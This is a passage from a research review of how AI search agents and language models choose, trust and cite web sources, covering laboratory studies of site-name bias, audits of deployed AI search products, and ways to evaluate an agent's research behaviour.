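ν reflects how common ties are. If two average sites tie half the time, ν is 2, and a site with a rating of 0.5 scores about 0.12. The agent would select that site's results 12 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average site.

All 12 models favored some sites and avoided others in each kind of search. The table shows the lowest and highest scores any model gave to some of the most common sites.

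| Search | Site | Scores across models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | +11 to +25 |
| Products | Amazon | −6 to +27 |
| Products | Reddit | −37 to −13 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 to +21 |
| Hotels | Expedia | −21 to −3 |
| Hotels | Facebook | −52 to −19 |
| Papers | ACL Anthology | +16 to +47 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 to +34 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 to −5 |

The models largely agreed on which sites to favor. Among the four most common sites in each kind of search, only Amazon and eBay were favored by some models and avoided by another, GPT-5.4 nano. Fame alone can't explain the models' preferences, because they consistently avoided Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, three of the best-known sites on the web.

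These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues also paired results where one met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. Agents typically chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favored site and the better one came from a disfavored site, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. Avoidance had the larger effect, since agents usually passed over the better result more often when it came from a disfavored site than when the worse result came from a favored one.

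The researchers used the same runs to classify the sites and count these choices, which could exaggerate the gap slightly. "Worse" here is a judgment based on a title and a snippet. An agent that chose a Walmart product with no visible price, for example, may have guessed correctly that it was within the user's budget.

### Hiding and swapping the names

Song and colleagues tested how much the name itself mattered by replaying saved searches with 11 of the models. They first removed the web addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website", then restored the addresses and finally the names. Restoring both raised the scores of favored sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of disfavored sites by 5.9. In nine of the models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

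Among the most common sites, significant scores were typically about +15 or −18 points. These figures cover a different set of sites, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the name accounts for less than half of the preference. The rest could reflect differences that the list of requirements missed. For example, a Facebook post might mention a suitable hotel without offering a way to book it.

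Swapping the addresses gives a cleaner test. The researchers matched items from a favored site with items from a disfavored one. They showed the agent each pair with its real addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders, keeping the titles and text the same. An agent that ignored addresses would pick the item with the favored site's address half the time.

| Search | How often models picked the item with the favored address |
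|---|---|
| Products | 60–82% |
| Hotels | 51–62% |
| Papers | 54–61% |

Every model leaned toward the favored address in every kind of search, although three of the hotel results were small or uncertain enough to be due to chance. The effect for papers was modest, even though models had strongly favored arXiv and the ACL Anthology. Much of that preference may come from the text in those results, which could match the user's request more closely than a blog post does.

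Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) found that outlet names also affect which news articles models select (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). They took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the political left, center and right, and for each event gave models one article of each kind to choose from. Some runs hid the outlets' names, some showed them, and others switched them between articles.

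Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices considerably, and switching the names moved the choices toward the articles that now carried the favored ones. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they often chose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of one of those outlets. Researchers who looked only at which articles the models chose could therefore mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for their political views.

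### What a name tells a model

An agent can use a site's name to infer information that a result leaves out. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither result showed a price. The agent chose the one from Walmart over the one from eBay, citing "typical Walmart pricing".

The researchers tested this explanation by giving five models matched pairs of products from a favored and a disfavored shop. In one version, they added the same suitable price to both products. In two others, they left the price out and told the models either that the web address was unrelated to the price or that the disfavored shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the favored shop's product.

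| Model | No change | Same price shown | Told address is unrelated to price | Told other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Supplying the price helped in every case but made a large difference only for the two smallest open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B. Qwen3.5 still chose the favored shop's product about 94% of the time. Because this test didn't swap the addresses, it can't rule out that the favored shop's products were also better in ways the requirements didn't cover.

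Models' source preferences also depend on the subject. Khan and colleagues showed 12 models pairs of papers with the same content but different journals or conferences attached, and asked which to recommend for a seminar. Models chose papers labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health but 19% for computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. These preferences are more discriminating than simple trust in a famous name, but the results don't show whether they lead to better answers.

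The adjustment was less reliable when Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently favored journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. But some preferred news sources with more followers on X, while others preferred those with fewer. Models also judged an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date, although both contain the same information.

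A source's name can lose its effect on a model when written in a less recognizable form. GPT-4.1 nano favored Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this dependence on the form of a name by impersonating a trusted source.

### Invented newspapers and government offices

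Real source names carry associations, such as with politics and readership. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided these by inventing the sources along with the facts. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organization that disagreed on one detail, such as where a company had its headquarters. Each table was attributed to a government office, a newspaper, a named individual or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. Each model had to choose between the two versions.

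The researchers first measured how likely the model was to choose each version when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and calculated

Source preference = P(chooses A, with sources) − P(chooses A, without sources)

A model might choose version A with a probability of 55% before the researchers add sources, and 75% after they attribute version A to a government office and version B to an individual. Its preference for the government office would then be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model had for the answer itself. The researchers also showed every pair of tables in both orders.

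All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one labeled as having none. Overall, they ranked government offices highest, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media accounts at the bottom. Eleven models ranked both government offices and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. Letting models say the question couldn't be answered made little difference to the ranking, and most models rarely chose that option.

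All the models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Khan and colleagues' results for follower counts were less consistent. The two experiments used different models, and Schuster and colleagues asked theirs to choose between facts rather than judge journalistic standards.

The models answered without reasoning or searching for more evidence, so the experiment measures how a model treats a source when it has no other information. A research agent could look up the company's headquarters elsewhere.

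### Repetition beats authority

Repeating a claim was enough to overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government office against social media accounts in three ways:

| What the model saw from social media | Average shift toward social media (points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |
| One table, attributed to two accounts | 6.2 |

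In both cases where the table appeared twice, every model switched from the government's version to the social media version. When two accounts supported a claim but the table appeared only once, the models kept the government's version, so they were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of sources behind it.

Schuster and colleagues review research on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more accurate after hearing it again. In at least one experiment, this effect outweighed the credibility of the source. The models' behavior looks similar. It also partly resembles the shortcut that Metzger and Flanagin call consistency, but people who use that shortcut look for a second, independent source, while a second copy from the same account was enough to sway the models.

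Reworded copies in a set of search results are harder to detect than exact duplicates, which are easy to remove. Such copies misled the search agents that Yang, Zeng and Li tested with false claims added to Wikipedia passages.

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by retraining a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model and trained another copy to give the same answers as the original, whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimized

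Loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, new without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, new with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second trains it to ignore the repetition.

This, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when a government office disagreed with a social media account. The training examples had included only newspapers and individuals, so what the model learned carried over to other kinds of source. But the combination also reduced the model's preference for a government office over no source from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

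### Instructions and self-reports

Asking a model to ignore the source rarely works. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favor any outlet in the AllSides test, their choices barely changed, and some moved further toward left-leaning and centrist outlets. Song and colleagues got the same result when they told models that an address had no bearing on price. Allouah and colleagues also found that telling shopping agents to ignore position did little.

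Instructions have more effect when they give a model something specific to look for. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 nano had to choose between Amazon sellers. It picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. With a similar instruction about delivery, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Song and colleagues also changed models' choices by telling them that the disfavored shop was cheap, even though the models had no evidence for this. A developer could use such instructions to counter a model's preference, but would have to know which sites the model disfavors and could easily introduce a new bias.

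Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and not to be influenced by repetition. The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

Models' statements about which sources they trust also don't reliably predict which ones they choose, so developers have to observe an agent's choices directly. Khan and colleagues found that stated and actual rankings matched closely for some models and sources but not for others. In 195 comparisons, Schuster and colleagues found that models usually overstated their actual preferences, but in 38 cases they stated the opposite preference.

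### Citing from memory

When a model recommends papers without searching, its choices reflect what it learned in training rather than a search engine's ranking. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from computer science papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. The papers came out after GPT-4's training cutoff, so it couldn't have memorized their reference lists.

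The references GPT-4 suggested resembled the authors' choices in many ways, but GPT-4 favored highly cited papers more than the authors did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same pattern. The references that the models made up had characteristics similar to those of the real papers they suggested, a sign that the models had learned general citation patterns as well as particular titles.

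Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale in *Citing Less Critically*. They removed each citing sentence from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write a new one with the same number of citations. The papers that models cited to support a claim typically had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers that people cited for that purpose.

Some of that gap may come from how the researchers matched references to a database. They found 87% of the human citations there but only 40 to 82% of the models', partly because models invented or garbled references. Models probably recall famous papers more accurately, so the matched references could overstate their tendency to cite popular work.

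The two studies disagree about whether models favor newer or older papers than people do. According to a summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), the models Algaba and colleagues tested favored more recent work than people did. Liu and colleagues found that models preferred older work, most strongly for critical citations, where they chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did. The studies used different models and sets of papers, and neither finding is settled for models in general.

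Models were also less critical than people. About 19% of the human citations challenged a paper or contrasted it with the authors' own work, compared with 11 to 17% of the models'. When a person had written a critical sentence, the model's replacement was critical only 35 to 51% of the time, and in 12 to 31% of cases it supported the cited paper instead. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed this, so better access to papers may not make models more critical of them.

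Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10% of cases, while the models cited those authors or their collaborators in at most 1.6%. This difference may be weak evidence about what the models learned, because the prompts gave each paper's title, venue and year but apparently not its authors, so the models had no information about whose collaborators to favor.

### References and tone

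The strongest evidence that models and people respond to different cues comes from older models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed each model one passage for each side, in both orders, and recorded how often its answer agreed with each.

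The researchers then had another model rewrite the passages that answered yes. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made a passage slightly less convincing, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Making the passage more relevant to the question had a much larger effect. One successful change was to begin the passage by stating that it was about the question.

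People often respond differently to references. Most of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study took a reference list as a reason to trust an article, and in Li and Aral's experiment, links raised people's trust in an answer even when the links were broken. But these references were visible features of a whole page or answer. Wan and colleagues added references to short passages of plain text, where a model may have had less reason to treat them as a sign of quality.

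The newer findings on source names don't contradict this result. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their models could not react to who had published a passage. Schuster and colleagues instead removed differences in style by putting the facts in plain tables. Together, the experiments suggest that the publisher's name influences models more than writing style does, but nobody has varied both in the same test.

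Wan and colleagues' five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also long out of date. Reference lists can influence a model in a different role, as they did the model raters in Hou and colleagues' more recent study. A model might ignore references when weighing evidence but still reward them when grading another model's answer.

### Comparing models with people

The table sorts these cues by how models' responses compare with people's. Only the citation studies gave people and models the same task, so the other rows compare separate experiments.

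| Cue | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the source | Trust names they recognize | Favor institutions and certain well-known sites, but avoid others | Partly similar |
| Popularity | Trust what many others trust | Usually favor larger audiences | Similar |
| Repetition | Find repeated claims more believable | Switch to the repeated claim | Similar |
| Highly cited papers | Cite them often | Cite them more often | Stronger in models |
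| Criticism of cited work | 19% of citations | 11–17% | Weaker in models |
| References on a page | Often take them as reassuring | Little or no effect in 2024 | Different |
| Gender of a named person | Some studies find more trust in men | Slightly favor women | Opposite |

The gender result comes from Schuster and colleagues, who also gave some of their invented people ages and academic titles. Most models favored older people and those with titles, but all these effects were weak. Some human biases may also be weaker in models' reading lists. *Who Gets Cited?* reviews earlier work in which models' recommendations favored authors by gender, ethnicity or country less than real citations did. These findings suggest that models don't simply absorb every bias in their training text, since their preference for famous papers is much clearer.

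Schuster and colleagues think models learn human judgments of credibility from their training data. The models ranked institutions above individuals, which fits that view, but the experiment didn't test it. Khan and colleagues tested one simple version of the idea by searching ten collections of pretraining text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News often appeared near the phrase, but models ranked it low. CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often, but models ranked them high. Counting mentions can't distinguish praise from criticism, so the models could still have learned their rankings from the training text.

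At least some of what looks like a human preference for certain names must also depend on what developers do after pretraining. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same version of Llama, so their pretraining was identical. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning written by another model, its own DeepSeek-R1. The two models' source preferences differed markedly.

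## What deployed AI search systems look up and cite

Researchers can rearrange search results or swap site names in a laboratory to see how a model reacts, or they can audit a product that people use by recording which sites it cites.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI systems with Google and Bing on the same queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studies the summaries Google shows above its search results. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examines which news outlets models cite in the Search Arena conversations. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) checks cited pages for AI-generated text. The conversations donated to Amani and colleagues record the pages a search returned as well as those the system cited.

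| Audit | Systems | Date | Size | How the researchers scored sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | March–May 2025 | 24,069 conversations | Combined expert ratings of news sites |
| Zhang and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot, Google AI Mode | Keywords from July–August 2025 | 55,936 queries | Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets |
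| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | March–April 2026 | 55,393 queries | The same combined ratings as Yang |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Published 2026 | 712 queries | A detector of AI-generated text |
| Amani and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek | Published September 2026 | 171,264 conversations, plus 1,000 prompts rerun | Popularity of the site |

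### What an audit can't see

Apart from the few pages that models cite from memory, a site appears in an answer only if the search software returns it and the model then picks it:

P(site cited) = P(site returned) × P(model cites it, if returned)

Suppose two systems each cite Reuters in 20% of their answers. In the first, the search software returns Reuters for 25% of questions and the model cites it in 80% of those cases. In the second, the software returns Reuters for 80% of questions and the model cites it in 25% of those cases. Only the first model shows any sign of favoring Reuters, but readers can't tell this from the citations alone.

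Most auditors see only the citations. Amani and colleagues could compare the citations with the pages the search returned, but even that comparison can't establish that the models inherited their behavior from human demonstrations. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data or retrain the models on different data to see whether the behavior changes. Yang acknowledges that an observational study can't pinpoint the causes of citation patterns in such systems.

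Researchers sometimes test a model through its API, the connection that other programs use, instead of the website or app, so their results may differ from what users see. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that the API's citations matched ChatGPT's more often by site than by exact page.

### When agents search and what they ask

Amani and colleagues reran 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users through the APIs of four companies. Half of the prompts had originally led to a search. The table combines these tests with the donated conversations.

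| Platform | Prompts that led to a search (API) | Queries per user message (product) | Results per query (product) | Share of results cited (product) | Share of results cited (API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 140 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude | 825 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| Grok | 766 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 584 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 34.1% | not available |

Searching didn't always improve the answers. The researchers reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off, and another model scored the answers for factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Without search, GPT-5.3's average fell from 3.50 to 2.81, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 3.29 to 3.41. The change for Claude is too small to mean much, since the scoring model's ratings were within a point of human ratings only 67% of the time.

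The products also searched differently. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, which people rarely do, while Claude sent one at a time. But Grok and DeepSeek also sent one query at a time when the researchers used their APIs, so the pattern probably depends more on the instructions and software around the model than on a habit learned from people.

Later queries tended to add dates, places and names. People narrow their searches too, but narrowing is efficient, so a model could have learned it from being rewarded for correct answers.

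### Citations and the usual ranking

AI search systems' citations often don't closely match the top of an ordinary results page, which suggests that the systems don't simply rely on the top results. Zhang and colleagues found that 37% of the domains in their data appeared only in the AI systems' citations, and 38% appeared in both AI and ordinary search.

Where the two overlapped, the shared sites were most often the ones that ordinary search engines ranked first. The first position accounted for 23.3% of the matches on Bing and 14.5% on Google. With about ten results on a page, an even spread would put roughly 10% in each position, so Google's first result was modestly overrepresented.

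Google's AI Overviews show a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues compared each summary's citations with the ordinary results on the same page:

| Part of the first page | Share of cited domains found there |
|---|---|
| Top 5 links | 31.5% |
| Top 10 links | 48.0% |
| Whole page | 70.2% |
| Not on the page | 29.8% |

These pages had about 32 links on average, so the top five made up about a sixth of the links but matched almost a third of the cited domains. Citations therefore leaned somewhat toward the top results, which relevance alone could explain. But more than two-thirds of the cited domains were not among those top five, which counts against simple reliance on Google's top results.

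It doesn't rule out a position effect inside the system. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI systems diverge from ordinary search because they break a question into smaller queries. Suppose someone asks whether creatine is safe for teenagers, and the system searches separately for creatine's side effects and for pediatricians' advice. It could cite the top result of each search even if neither page appears in the results for the original question. Auditors don't see those intermediate lists, so they can't tell whether the model favors the top results.

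### Credibility of the cited sites

The AI systems that Zhang and colleagues tested did not cite more credible sites than ordinary search engines did. On a scale from −10 to 10, Bing's results averaged 4.4 and Google's 2.5. Four of the AI systems fell between them, and ChatGPT and Gemini scored slightly below Google.

The ratings cover only some sites, and Wikipedia, which scored −0.9, made up about a third of all appearances by rated sites. It accounted for 41% of Gemini's rated citations, which helps explain why Gemini came last. A rater who trusted Wikipedia more could have changed the ranking.

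Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this result. On their scale from 0 to 1, sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page. Much of the difference probably comes from social media and similar sites, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations.

The advantage disappears near the top of the page. Google's first result averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the AI Overview's citations on the same queries. The top three results also scored slightly higher. By this measure, a model that relied on Google's first result would have used slightly more credible sites than the AI Overviews did. But a credible site can still publish a mistaken page, and about 40% of the AI Overviews' citations had no rating.

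### A few outlets and a long tail

Familiar outlets dominate some systems' news citations. Yang examined 366,087 citations, 9% of which went to news sites. The percentages below are shares of those news citations.

| Company | Most cited outlets | Share of the top 20 outlets | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reuters 22.8%, Associated Press 12.2%, Financial Times 7.0% | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | Indiatimes 4.3%, Forbes 2.5%, Al Jazeera 2.5% | 31.9% | 0.69 |
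| Perplexity | BBC 3.2%, Yahoo 2.7%, 163.com 2.0% | 28.5% | 0.77 |

The Gini index measures how unevenly citations are spread. It is 0 if every cited site gets the same number and approaches 1 if a few sites get nearly all of them. It can be misleading because citing more sites may raise it. For example, a system that cites two sites ten times each has an index of 0, but citing two more sites once each raises it to 0.41. This is why Perplexity has a higher index than Google, even though it cited more news sites (1,430 versus 881) and its top 20 outlets received a smaller share of its citations.

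The differences between companies' products, including OpenAI's reliance on Reuters and the Associated Press, point to something specific to each company, such as its search software, business agreements or later training. A preference for well-known names learned from human writing should produce similar lists across companies, because that writing mentions the same famous outlets whichever company trains on it. Yang compared the models' mixes of outlets on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and those from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. In laboratory tests, models that chose from the same results largely agreed on which sites to favor.

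Licensing is one possible explanation. OpenAI has content agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time, which are four of its five most-cited outlets. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023, is missing from OpenAI's top 20 but comes fifth on Perplexity's list. It is also missing from Google's top 20, so the lawsuit may not be the reason. Yang did not test whether agreements affected citations.

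User ratings are a less likely explanation. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between people's votes and the quality or political leaning of the outlets. OpenAI's raters may have had different preferences, but training on votes like these would do little to make a model favor Reuters.

Search results are already somewhat concentrated on a few sites before the model chooses among them. Amani and colleagues found that ten domains supplied 21.3% of the results returned to ChatGPT and 32.3% of those returned to Grok. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent in DeepSeek's results but absent from the other systems' results.

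The best evidence from deployed systems for a preference for familiar names is Amani and colleagues' finding that the pages models cited tended to come from more popular sites than the returned pages as a whole. This fits both an inherited habit and the results of laboratory tests of site names. But popular sites may also have had the most useful pages or ranked higher in the results, and the researchers did not adjust for either.

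Zhang and colleagues found that five of the six AI systems typically cited sites less popular than those Google returned. The two findings are compatible, because the search software may bring in many obscure sites, from which the model picks the better-known ones.

### AI-generated pages among the sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos found that AI search systems cite many obscure, automatically written pages, which a strong preference for familiar names should keep out. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four systems, collected 26,266 cited pages and extracted text from 19,154. A detector called Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

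| System | Share of cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the overall figure would be about 23%. That estimate is rough, since some of the 105 articles may have been written by people.

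Most of the AI-generated pages came from little-known sites. The 25 most-cited domains accounted for 24% of all citations but only 3% of the AI-generated pages. Some of these pages were on familiar sites, including Reddit, the Times of India and the US National Institutes of Health's archive of papers. AI-generated text isn't necessarily wrong, however.

Publishers' decisions could help explain this. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, more often than sites that spread misinformation do. If a system complies with those blocks, its model will receive fewer reputable pages, regardless of how it selects sources.

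Blocking may affect Google's AI Overviews less. During Xu and colleagues' study, publishers could keep their pages out of the summaries only with controls that also affected their ordinary search listings. In September 2025, a US judge found too little evidence to grant publishers an opt-out from Google's AI products (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). A publisher might therefore block ChatGPT but stay available to Google.

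Other publishers want AI systems to cite them. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe brands that promote AI-generated lists of the "best" products in which they rank first. Such a page could be cited because its wording closely matches a question, even if the publisher's reputation plays no part in the model's choice.

Zhang and colleagues found that pages cited by AI systems were somewhat easier to read than those in ordinary results. The number of outgoing links also helped identify sites that only the AI systems cited. The researchers didn't test whether the links caused the citations, so this pattern may not reflect the human habit of taking references as a sign of reliability. Sites that publish long, well-organized guides may simply have more links.

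### How many citations, and whether they hold up

AI search products vary widely in how many pages they cite. In Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 pages per question, while the other three systems cited 7 to 8. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT cited only 4.0 pages per reply with a search, and Grok cited 0.7. These differences suggest that human raters' liking for citations didn't shape these products, since most of them would then cite heavily.

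Product settings probably account for some of this variation. Grok cited 5.7 pages per reply through its API, compared with 0.7 otherwise, but the questions and model versions also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of settings alone. Allaham and Diakopoulos also opened each product's full list of sources, which may partly explain their higher count for ChatGPT. An auditor can't tell from a long list whether the model learned to produce it or the company chose to display it.

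An early test of citation accuracy came from Columbia University's Tow Center in March 2025. Researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). An answer counted as completely correct only if all four were right (Plagiarism Today, *AI Search Fails at Citation*, 2025). The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly (Computing, *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy*), with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3 (eWeek).

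The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. A person who trusted the top results would therefore have done well, so the tools' errors don't seem to come from copying that habit. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, which may have kept the tools from reaching the original articles. The tools also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. Licensing agreements with publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations.

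The Tow Center's task was unusual, so its error rate doesn't apply to everyday questions. In Amani and colleagues' much newer data, only 1 to 2% of citations appeared to be invented links, though a real link can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split Google’s AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages the summary cited. About one claim in nine lacked support, as Petrova (2026) reported in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries aren’t…*.

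| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

One AI Overview contradicted its source by stating that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon. The source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

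The 11% total may be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read cited social media pages, which could have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every claim they might have, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed before the researchers collected the pages. The total could also be too low, because a claim counted as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it, even if the citation beside the claim pointed elsewhere.

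Amani and colleagues found that only 30 to 46% of claims had support from the citations directly after them. Some of the rest had support from other citations in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53% of claims relied on pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites cited in AI Overviews had little to do with whether the claims matched what those sites said. Poor source choice doesn't explain most of the unsupported claims. Removing an inherited preference for certain names might change which sites a system cites, but it probably wouldn't make the system report them more accurately.

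## How to check whether a model's research behavior is sound

An agent that reads the top result and stops may be doing what a sensible person in a hurry would do, so a developer has to decide when a shortcut counts as a mistake before testing the agent.

### When a shortcut is good enough

Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, treat a search as a series of decisions about how to use a limited budget of effort. At each step, the searcher either reads the next document in an existing list or starts a new list with another query. The searcher earns a reward for useful documents, and the best strategy earns the most before the budget runs out. The simplest strategy they consider is reading one list from the top down. It may also be hard to improve on when the ranking is accurate and the budget is small.

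For a question with one right answer, further checking is worthwhile if

increase in the chance of being right × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose the top result is right 90% of the time, and five more minutes of checking would raise that to 96%. If a mistake would waste half an hour of the user's time, checking saves an average of 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 minutes but takes five, so the agent should stop. If the question is about a drug dose, the extra checking is worthwhile. The same reasoning can justify trusting a publisher with a good record.

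But the 90% is an average over many questions, and it no longer applies once the agent has read good evidence against the top result. It also applies only if nobody is exploiting the agent's trust. Shah and Ozgur point out that someone could get a false page to the top through search-engine optimization, paid placement or tampering with the search service. People who want to mislead agents have more reason to do this as agents come to trust the top result more.

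In Shah and Ozgur's invented worlds, an agent could have caught the false article without knowing anything about the subject, because the article relied on studies or quotations that no other page mentioned.

A shortcut is therefore a reasonable place to start, but not a reason to ignore better evidence. By that standard, sound research behavior has four parts:

- Accuracy: the agent's answers are right, both on ordinary questions and when some results are misleading.
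- Citation support: the cited pages back the claims attached to them.
- Response to counter-evidence: the agent changes its answer or becomes less confident when it finds good evidence against it, but not when the evidence is weak.
- Calibration: the agent's confidence matches its record, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The list leaves out approval from human raters because Search Arena's voters favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. An agent could match their preferences perfectly and still cite badly.

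### Questions with known answers

The simplest check is to ask questions whose answers the developer already knows. In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) set 89 tasks, such as counting the recalls of a type of medical device or tracing a claim to its original source. About 40% came from research that their company, FutureSearch, had done for clients. Because the web changes, they saved thousands of pages for each task and built a tool that imitates Google but returns only saved pages. The tool starts from a live Google search, so people's past clicks can still influence the order of the results.

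An agent can get the right answer without doing the research. It may remember the answer from training, or its searches may turn up the test itself, a problem that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines in public benchmarks. Bosse and colleagues published only a sample of their tasks for this reason.

Some questions also have no settled answer to score against. When the task was to estimate the probability that a claim is true, Bosse and colleagues compared the agent's estimate, a, with a human analyst's, h:

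Score = 1 − |a − h| / max(h, 1 − h)

If the analyst gives a true claim a 60% probability and the agent gives it 95%, the agent scores only 0.42, even though its estimate is closer to the truth. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that an agent better than the analysts could lose points this way.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents 50 short-answer questions, half of which they had altered so that no correct answer existed. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall accuracy, at 40%, because it usually refused to answer, but it got none of the answerable questions right. Gemini's agent got 12% of the answerable questions right and recognized none of the unanswerable ones. The researchers had picked questions that other agents struggled with, so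 these scores don't represent everyday performance.

Forecasting questions can test calibration, and no web page can contain the answer if the event hasn't happened yet. According to FutureSearch's *evals* page, its latest test has 2,015 yes-or-no questions, which agents research using pages saved before the outcome. It uses the Brier score, the average of (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives 90% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81 on that question, while one that gives 60% scores 0.36.

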